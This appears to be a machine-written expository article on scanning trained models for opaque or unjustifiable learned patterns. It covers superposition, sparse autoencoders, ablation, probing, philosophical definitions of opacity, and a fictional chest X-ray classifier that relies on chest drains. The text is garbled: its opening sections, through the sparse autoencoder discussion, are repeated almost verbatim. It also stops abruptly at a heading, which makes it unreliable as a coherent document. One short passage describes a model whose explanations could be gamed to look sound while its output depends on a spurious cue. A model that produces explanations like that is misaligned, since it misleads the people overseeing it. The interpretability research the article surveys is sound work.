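# Automated Detection of Opaque and Hard-to-Justify Patterns in Machine-Learning Models

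## What it means to scan a trained model for its patterns

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules. During training it picks up regularities in the examples, called learned patterns, and its outputs depend on them. Some of these patterns are ones its makers hoped for, others are accidents of the data, and some are hard for anyone to describe. Automated scanning uses software to find the patterns in a trained model and to score each one on how hard it is to understand and how well a person could justify basing a decision on it.

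People first inspected models this way by hand. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualized what the filters of an image network responded to, and found edges in the early layers and more complicated shapes in later ones. A year later Karpathy and colleagues examined individual neurons in text models and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this history and dates the jump in scale to mid-2024, by which time a method called the sparse autoencoder could extract separate units from models with billions of parameters. Some of these inventories contain millions of units, too many for anyone to read through, so the scoring has to be automatic too.

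### Training sets the weights, and nobody picks the patterns

A neural network consists of layers of small calculations. Each neuron takes the numbers $x$ coming from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and, in the commonest design, passes the result on only if it is positive:

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

The number $a$ is the neuron's activation for that input. Once training is over, the activations change from one input to the next while the weights stay fixed.

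Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs some examples through the network, measures the error, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes those changes. It repeats this many thousands of times. People choose the examples, the measure of error and the layout of the network, but as Barez and colleagues point out, they do not specify what the model learns. The procedure also does not favour patterns that people would find natural, which *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) gives as the reason it is so hard to identify a clear function for a single neuron or layer.

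An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. In this condition air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Suppose also that the finished network works by three patterns:

- Pattern A responds to the visible edge of the lung, where it has come away from the chest wall.
- Pattern B responds to a chest drain, the tube that a patient under treatment already has.
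- Pattern C responds to some mixture of image qualities that nobody can name.

All three patterns reduce the training error, so training keeps them. Pattern B helps because doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020, *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*), so the tube and the diagnosis often appear together in the hospital's archive.

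The hospital is fictitious, but pattern B has a real counterpart. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues of a network trained on a large public X-ray collection. The network scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking of sick above healthy. Pedersen and colleagues found a smaller gap in their own experiment with a different medical model, 0.840 against 0.812. They also found the drain labels unreliable, because three of the five images they examined by eye showed a drain despite a label of "no drain". A comparison like this works only if somebody already suspects drains and has decent labels for them. Scanning is appealing because it can start from the inside of the model, without a list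 of suspected patterns.

### Why a single neuron is hard to read

Scanning the inside of a model requires parts that can be inspected individually. Neurons seem the obvious choice. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like, so access is not an obstacle.

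Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active isn't enough to tell which of the four is present. Other neurons have a single meaning, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that both kinds can occur in the same layer.

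The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a network with two neurons, whose activations can be plotted on a flat sheet with one axis for each neuron. A feature is a direction on the sheet, and the stronger the feature, the further the activation moves in that direction. The researchers gave the model five features to store, some more important than others, and varied how often each feature appeared.

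When the features were present most of the time, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

The pentagon arrangement causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one feature is fully active, a readout of its neighbour shows about 31% of full strength even though the neighbour is absent. Directions further round the pentagon give a negative readout, which is removed because neurons pass on only positive values. Rare features seldom appear together, so the remaining interference does little harm,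 and the model can represent three extra features. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of the sheet. However the pentagon is turned, two or three of its five directions have a positive component along that axis, so the neuron is active for two or three different features.

This matters little in two dimensions, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$, so a real layer has room for a great many. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far their toy results apply to real networks.

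Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues describe a case without it. Take one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D (unrelated to the X-ray patterns), each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the average loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. If this argument is right, making a network's activity sparser would not be enough to make each neuron represent one feature.

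### What a sparse autoencoder does about it

If features are directions, one can try to recover the directions and use them as units in place of the neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network for this purpose. Researchers train it on recorded activations of the model and leave the model itself alone. Given an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, the SAE computes a long list of feature activations $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from them:

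$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of one feature and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active for any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the toy picture, a successful SAE would return the five points of the pentagon instead of the two axes. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, training the SAE on 8 billion recorded activations, and mostly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 features. They judged these features far easier to interpret than the neurons.

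Such a dictionary may omit much of what the model has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training four types of SAE on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. All four SAEs reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most frequent. This is a problem for a scan, because the patterns that are rarely active may be the ones an inspector most wants to see.

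The dictionary also has no single correct size. In a larger dictionary, a feature tends to split into several narrower ones, which *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) presents as a challenge to the idea that SAEs find one true set of units. I would therefore read an SAE's output as one possible, incomplete inventory of a model's patterns.

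## What it means to scan a trained model for its patterns

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules. During training it picks up regularities in the examples, called learned patterns, and its outputs depend on them. Some are patterns its makers hoped it would learn, others are accidents of the data, and some are hard for anyone to describe. Automated scanning uses software to find the patterns in a trained model and to score each one on how hard it is to understand and how well a person could justify basing a decision on it.

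People first did this kind of inspection by hand. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus showed what the filters of an image network responded to, and found edges in the early layers and more complicated shapes in later ones. A year later Karpathy and colleagues examined individual neurons in text models, and work of this kind found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and date the jump in scale to mid-2024, by which time a method called the sparse autoencoder could extract separate units from models with billions of parameters. Some of these inventories contain millions of units, more than anyone can read through, so the scoring has to be automated too.

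### Training sets the weights, and nobody picks the patterns

A neural network consists of layers of small calculations. Each neuron takes the numbers $x$ coming from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and, in a common design, passes the result on only if it is positive:

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

The number $a$ is the neuron's activation for that input. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with each input.

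Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs some examples through the network, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, repeating these steps many thousands of times. People choose the examples, the measure of error and the layout of the network, but, as Barez and colleagues point out, they do not specify what the model learns. The procedure also does not favour patterns that people would find natural. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) gives this as the reason it is often hard to assign a clear role to a single neuron or layer.

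An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. In this condition air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Suppose also that the finished network works by three patterns:

- Pattern A responds to the visible edge of the lung, where it has come away from the chest wall.
- Pattern B responds to a chest drain, the tube that a patient under treatment already has.
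- Pattern C responds to some mixture of image qualities that nobody can name.

All three patterns reduce the training error, so training keeps them. Pattern B helps because doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, as Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*. The tube and the diagnosis therefore often appear together in the hospital's archive.

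The hospital is fictitious, but pattern B has a real counterpart. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues of a network trained on a large public X-ray collection. The network scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of sick above healthy. Pedersen and colleagues found a smaller gap in their own experiment with a different medical model, 0.840 against 0.812. They also found that the drain labels were unreliable. Three of the five images they examined by eye showed a drain despite a label of "no drain". A comparison like this only works if somebody already suspects drains and has decent labels for them. Scanning is appealing because it can start from the inside of the model, without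 a list of suspected patterns.

### Why a single neuron is hard to read

Scanning the inside of a model requires units, meaning parts that researchers can inspect individually. Neurons are an obvious candidate, and they are easy to access. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

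Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so its activity alone doesn't show which of the four is present. Other neurons have a single meaning, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that both kinds can occur in the same layer.

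The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in a network small enough to draw. The network's two neurons can be drawn as the two axes of a flat sheet. Each feature is a direction on the sheet, and a stronger feature moves the activation further in that direction. The researchers gave this model five features to store, some more important than others, and varied how often each feature appeared.

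When the features were present most of the time, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence it stored all five, spread out like the points of a pentagon.

The pentagon arrangement causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one feature is fully active, the readout for an absent neighbour is about 31% of full strength. Directions further round the pentagon give negative readouts, which are removed by a rule that passes on only positive values. Rare features seldom appear together, so the remaining interference does little harm, and the model can represent three extra features.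 Each axis of the sheet corresponds to one neuron. At any rotation of the pentagon, two or three of its five directions have a positive component along a given axis, so that neuron is active for two or three different features.

This matters little in two dimensions, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$, so a real layer has room for a great many. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far their toy results apply to real networks.

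Superposition probably doesn't fully explain why some neurons respond to several features either. Bricken and colleagues describe a case with no superposition, in which one neuron can only be on or off and four equally common features are each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on for just one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron is on for two of the features, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The ambiguous neuron gives the lower loss, so on this argument, making a language model's activity sparser would not be enough to produce neurons that each represent one feature.

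### What a sparse autoencoder does about it

If features are directions, one can try to recover the directions and use them as units in place of the neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network for this purpose. Researchers train it on recorded activations of the model and leave the model itself alone. Given an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, the SAE computes a long list of feature activations $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from them:

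$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of one feature and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises activity so that only a few features are active for any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the toy example, a successful SAE would return the five points of the pentagon instead of the two axes. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations. They did most of their analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 features, which they found easier to interpret than the neurons.

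Such a dictionary may miss much of what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most frequent. This is a problem for a scan because a rarely active pattern may be exactly the one an inspector wants to see.

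The dictionary also has no single correct size. With a larger dictionary, a feature tends to split into several narrower ones, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) treats this as a challenge to the idea that SAEs find one true set of units. It is safer to treat an SAE's output as one possible, incomplete inventory of a model's patterns.

### Top inputs, attribution and ablation

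Scans use the same few tools for every kind of unit. The simplest is to run a large set of inputs through the model, record how active a unit is on each, and look at the inputs that activate it most. If the top twenty X-rays all show a drain, the unit probably responds to drains, though its weaker activity may have other causes. This method also doesn't show how the unit affects the output. Bricken and colleagues require both a description of when a feature is active and an effect on later layers that fits the description before they call the feature understood.

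Attribution is a way to estimate that effect. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines it as assigning credit or blame to the input features behind a prediction, and the same method works for units inside the network. When a unit feeds straight into the output score, its contribution is its activation times the connecting weight. In the invented classifier, the drain unit, with activation 3.0 and weight 0.4, adds 1.2 to the score for collapsed lung, and the lung-edge unit, with activation 1.0 and weight 0.9, adds 0.9. When more layers lie in between, researchers often replace the weight with the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes slightly. This approximation can be wrong about what would happen if the unit were removed entirely.

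Ablation settles the matter by actually taking the unit out. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, did this in language models that had to complete facts. For a neuron they set the activation to zero. An SAE feature does not exist as a separate part of the model, so they computed the features for the current activation, set the target feature to zero, rebuilt the activation from what remained and put it back in place of the original. Their measure of the effect is the share of the right answer's probability that disappears:

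$$\Delta \text{Prob} = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.32 gives 0.6. Chen and colleagues measured about this value, on average, when they removed the single most active feature at the best location in the network. This was roughly three times the figure for a neuron.

Rebuilding an activation from SAE features introduces the SAE's own errors along with the intended change, and these errors can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, and the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A fair ablation therefore compares the model's output after a feature is removed with its output when the activation is rebuilt with no features removed.

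### Encoded is not the same as relied on

Ablation matters because a model can contain information that has no influence on its output. Researchers usually look for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the model encodes the concept. Saying that the model relies on the concept is a stronger claim, because it means that the output changes when the concept changes.

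*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments in which probes recovered linguistic properties, such as the tense of a sentence, about equally well whether or not the model's task required them. A high probe score for a property is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on that property.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counted objects in simple images, handling each image as a grid of patches. They trained probes to read the count from individual patches. They also transplanted a patch's activation from one image into another to see whether the predicted count would change to match. In the final layers, probes read the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches changed nothing. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but transplanting a patch from a two-object image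 into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. This was one small network on artificial images, but it shows that probing can miss activations that affect a model's output and flag others that have no effect.

A stricter test combines the two methods. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find a concept's direction, removed that direction from the activations and measured the change in performance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies a similar test to SAE features. Ablating the features that both the probe and the model used flipped the model's output far more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe used.

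The distinction between encoding information and using it matters in medicine. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) examined chest X-ray models for information about patients' race and sex, and found that a method from earlier work could not establish whether the models used this information in their predictions. There may be little to object to if the invented classifier encodes a patient's sex but its output doesn't change when that information is removed, but there is reason to object if ablating the drain unit halves the predicted probability of a collapsed lung.

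### Understanding a pattern and justifying it

A scan has to assess whether a person can understand each pattern that a model relies on, and whether a person could justify basing a decision on it. A pattern's opacity is how difficult it is for a stated observer to understand with a stated amount of effort. Its defensibility is how well evidence, subject knowledge and the applicable rules support its use.

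A pattern can be easy to understand and still be hard to justify, as Pattern B is. Anyone can understand "there is a drain in the picture", but no doctor should want a diagnosis to depend on it, because the drain is there only after somebody else has made the diagnosis. The patients who most need the classifier don't have a drain yet. Pattern A is both understandable and justifiable. Pattern C is opaque, which makes it harder to find out whether it is justifiable but does not settle the question. So far, it could be a real sign of disease that radiologists have no word for, or it could be noise from one particular scanner.

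Interest in systems that handle this kind of trade-off themselves predates most of the tools. Richard Mallah discussed the idea in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a survey of research topics that he last edited in January 2017. He wrote that a system would ideally judge how risky or uncertain a situation is and report more to its human operators when the stakes are high. It would also choose its own point on the frontier between accuracy and interpretability, where gaining more of one means losing some of the other. To choose that point, a system needs a numerical measure of interpretability, and much of the later work on scoring is an effort to supply one.

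Mallah also warned that once a system produces explanations, the function that generates them may become gameable. A developer who tunes the X-ray classifier until its explanations look good could end up with a model whose explanations highlight the lung edge while its output still depends on the drain.

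## What makes a learned pattern opaque

Pattern C in the invented X-ray classifier is opaque in the everyday sense that nobody can say what it responds to. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define opacity more exactly, but some ordinary systems count as opaque under one definition but not another. Anyone who builds an opacity score has to pick one of these definitions, even if unknowingly.

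### Definitions that start from the person

The idea of epistemic opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. In 2004 he called the link between a simulation's starting point and its result epistemically opaque because people cannot directly inspect and check most of the steps in between. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) uses this passage to argue that simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy are opaque. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know everything about it that bears on whether to accept its result, and as essentially opaque to them if a being of their kind could never know all of this.

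Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, modifies the definition so that a process is opaque when the person responsible for the decision cannot survey its steps in time. For the X-ray classifier, that person could be the doctor who signs the diagnosis or the engineer who maintains the software, and the classifier may be opaque to one but not the other.

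A person could follow every multiplication in a neural network and still not know what the numbers stand for. Humphreys later called this representational opacity, as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts. In 2017, he and Ramón Alvarado wrote that opaque representations have features that match no familiar concept in language, and asked whether some of them are permanently unknowable. Pattern C may be such a representation.

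*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) sorts opacity by source. A company may keep its model secret, the people affected may lack the technical skill to read it, or the model may be too large and mathematically complicated for even a skilled reader with full access. Disclosure removes secrecy, and education or a hired expert makes up for lack of skill, but neither helps much with scale. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* argues that Burrell never defines opacity, and it treats opacity from scale as a variant of Humphreys's notion of opacity. Her list is still useful for deciding what to do about an opaque model, but it can't establish whether a model is opaque.

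### Definitions that start from the model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, approached the question from the other end and asked what would make a model transparent. He distinguished three properties:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
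- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure. For a linear model, for instance, they can prove that training converges to a unique solution.

Lipton conceded that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thought the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since a week is about four orders of magnitude longer than a minute, and a person could work through many models in a week that nobody could work through in a minute.

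Later writers also use Lipton's terms differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematical path from input to output can be fully examined. Read literally, this would make any neural network with published weights algorithmically transparent, whereas Lipton uses deep learning as his example of a method that lacks algorithmic transparency.

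Lipton was asking about training, and philosophers have since treated the opacity of training as a separate kind. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, which concerns how the finished network gets from input to output, from learning opacity, which concerns how training produced that network. Learning opacity doesn't depend on secrecy, because designers have full access to the training process and may still not understand it.

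A model can have either kind of opacity without the other. A network with two weights is easy to read, but explaining why the weights have their exact values could mean tracing thousands of small updates in order. A person can calculate each branching question in a huge decision tree directly from the training data, but the finished tree is too big to take in. Scans examine finished models, so they measure prediction opacity.

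### Where the definitions disagree

Lipton's three properties give these verdicts on some awkward cases:

| Case | Can a person simulate it? | Does each part have a meaning? | Do people understand its training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code of Linux | No | Mostly | There is no training |
| Decision tree with 4,096 leaves | One prediction, yes; the whole tree, no | Yes | Yes |
| Small linear model with unnamed inputs | Yes | No | Yes |
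| Network for modular addition, as trained | No | No | No |
| The same network after reverse-engineering | In outline | Mostly | Partly |

Zhang and colleagues call Linux interpretable, even though its millions of lines of code might overwhelm a developer, because they define a system as interpretable if someone can explain it to a human in understandable terms. They also call deep decision trees interpretable, and they accept that a person could not simulate either. Under Humphreys's definition, whether Linux is opaque depends on the person, since the maintainer of one driver may know that driver thoroughly and know little about the rest. Of the sources of opacity Burrell lists, secrecy does not apply because the code is public, but most people lack the skill to read it, and its scale makes it hard for experts to understand.

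The decision tree shows more clearly how the same model can be easy to follow for one prediction but hard to read as a whole. If its 4,096 leaves are balanced, any prediction takes 12 yes-or-no questions, since $2^{12} = 4096$, and a patient could follow their own path in a minute. Reading the whole tree means reading 4,095 questions. Lipton noticed this difference and suggested that simulatability may need two versions, one for the size of the model and one for the work behind a single prediction. Neither version quite covers a learned pattern. If the tree treated men and women differently in hundreds of separate branches, a reader would have to compare many paths to find the pattern, even though every path is short and every question is in plain English.

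Suppose a linear model computes the score $0.7x_1 - 1.2x_2 + 0.4x_3$ from three inputs whose meanings are undisclosed. With inputs of 2, 1 and 3, the score is 1.4, which anyone can check by hand. The model is therefore simulatable, but it is not decomposable by Lipton's definition, which explicitly excludes models with anonymous inputs. Zhang and colleagues would also reject it, because they require interpretable inputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, holds that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This example contradicts that claim unless simulating a model means understanding it as well as doing the arithmetic.

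Naming the inputs wouldn't make every pattern easy to understand. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. A part of a model can therefore seem clear on its own but mislead a reader who ignores the other parts.

### A network that stopped being opaque

Modular addition is clock arithmetic, in which nine hours after 7 o'clock is 4 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got almost all the others right. Judging by its published dimensions, the network has roughly 225,000 weights. The researchers could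 see every weight but could not tell from the numbers alone how the network added.

They worked out the method by hand:

1. The network places each number $a$ on a circle, as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number.
2. It combines the positions of $a$ and $b$ into the position of their sum, using the school identity $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching one for the sine.
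3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

One circle would barely separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the highest-scoring wrong answer, which scores $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.998$. The network uses five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle usually scores lower on the others.

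Several tests supported this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The analysis changed what people knew about the network but left its weights the same. The network therefore became less opaque under Humphreys's 2009 definition, which depends on what people know, but not under a definition based only on the weights.

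The change was only partial, however. Nanda and colleagues described what went into the network's middle layer and what came out, without explaining how the layer turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, tackled this layer in related networks that add on a 59-hour clock. They found that each neuron in effect supplies one thin rectangle under a curve, and that adding the rectangles approximates an integral with a simple exact value:

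$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\left(0,\ \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right)\cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the score from step 3, up to a constant. Each neuron has its own value of $\phi$, and these values are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum approximates the integral.

Questions about training took even longer to answer. Nanda and colleagues showed that the network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the circular method, and only afterwards lost the memorised answers. In 2026, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* still treated it as a separate question why training reliably produces these circular features from random starting weights.

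The result also did not hold for every similar network. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could make it learn a different algorithm. The "Clock" networks add angles, as above. The "Pizza" networks average the two points and work from the midpoint, which multiplies the score by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. On any one circle they do badly when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre whatever the sum is. Both kinds usually arrange the numbers in circles, so an inspector who looked only at the first layer could easily mistake one for the other.

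Zhong and colleagues found an automatic way to distinguish Pizza networks from Clock networks. They measured how much the score for the right answer varies among pairs of inputs that are the same distance apart, and divided that by how much it varies overall. The ratio was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of one abstract algorithm, so whether the networks learned the same pattern depends on how detailed the description is.

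### An opacity score needs an observer, a unit and a budget

In all of these cases, whether a pattern counts as opaque depends on who is inspecting, what they are inspecting and how much effort is available. An opacity score is incomplete unless it specifies all three.

Opacity depends on the observer. The addition network is opaque to a reader who doesn't know what a cosine is, but fairly clear to one who knows the published analysis. Even for the same observer, the score can change with the unit being scored. That unit could be one path through a decision tree or the whole tree, and in a neural network it could be a neuron, a feature from a sparse autoencoder or an entire algorithm.

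Without a limit on effort, every model that runs on a computer is simulatable, because a sufficiently patient person could do all the arithmetic by hand. Yip and colleagues measure understanding by how little computation someone needs to verify an explanation. Running a layer on every input requires a pass through its weights for each of the $59^2 = 3481$ input pairs, and they count this as no understanding, even though it predicts the layer's behaviour perfectly. They wanted a guarantee that takes about as much computation as a single pass plus one small step per input. The integral let them produce a meaningful error bound within that limit.

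Tests on people need the same care. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard protocol for measuring simulatability. An earlier study measured how far people's estimates of a model's output were from the actual output, while the 2020 survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The results are not comparable, even if both are labeled "simulatability".

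A usable claim about pattern C would therefore be quite long. It might read, "Ten radiologists each spent 15 minutes studying the 50 X-rays that activate this feature most, and then predicted its activity on new X-rays no better than chance." An engineer with a month and the hospital's equipment records might discover that the feature tracks one scanner. That wouldn't refute the radiologists' result, because the engineer is a different observer with much more time and information.

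### Is opacity only ignorance?

If opacity depends on the observer, it can be hard to distinguish from ignorance. A commenter on Schliesser's post asked whether the term also applies to cars, televisions and refrigerators, since the commenter didn't know how any of them worked. Another replied that one person's ignorance is irrelevant, and that the question is whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the cause when the system fails. They usually can for a refrigerator. Schliesser answered that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so whether a system counts as opaque depends on the circumstances.

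These replies answer the objection for refrigerators, but not for a network that no expert understands, whose opacity could still be ignorance that everyone shares. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has nothing to do with the limits of the people involved. Simple counting gives this some support. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs, but fewer than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ descriptions shorter than a million bits. Almost all of these functions therefore have no exact description that short, however clever the person looking for one. If a network has learned such a function, its opacity comes partly from the function itself.

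The budget still matters, since a mind that could hold a million bits at once could easily understand such a function. Trained networks are also far from a random sample of functions. Yip and colleagues take a network's success on new examples as a sign that it has learned something simpler than its size suggests, and the addition network supports this. This gives some reason to hope that many learned patterns have short descriptions, at least approximate ones, but any particular pattern may not. A failed search for a short description does not show that none exists. Before Nanda and colleagues found the circles, a scan for readable meaning in the addition network's raw weights could have scored it as hopelessly opaque.

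## What makes a learned pattern defensible

Once Nanda and colleagues had worked out how the addition network computes its answers, they could judge its method by the rules of arithmetic. There is no comparable standard for a pattern in a medical or lending model. Researchers don't even agree on what to call a pattern that a decision may rest on. Machine-learning papers mostly contrast spurious features with valid ones. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use the older phrase "right for the right reasons" and point out that success on a benchmark does not guarantee it. Bank supervisors look for "conceptual soundness", which in the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) from the FDIC, a US bank regulator, covers the quality of a model's design and the evidence for its methods and variables.

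None of these terms is broad enough. An applicant's religion could be a perfectly valid predictor of default in some lender's data, and it would still be illegal to use. Defensibility has to include the law as well as the evidence, and four tests cover most of it:

1. The pattern holds outside the data the model trained on.
2. It comes back when someone retrains the model from a different random start.
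3. A plausible cause or established subject knowledge ties it to the outcome.
4. The rules that apply permit its use in this decision.

### Holding up in new data

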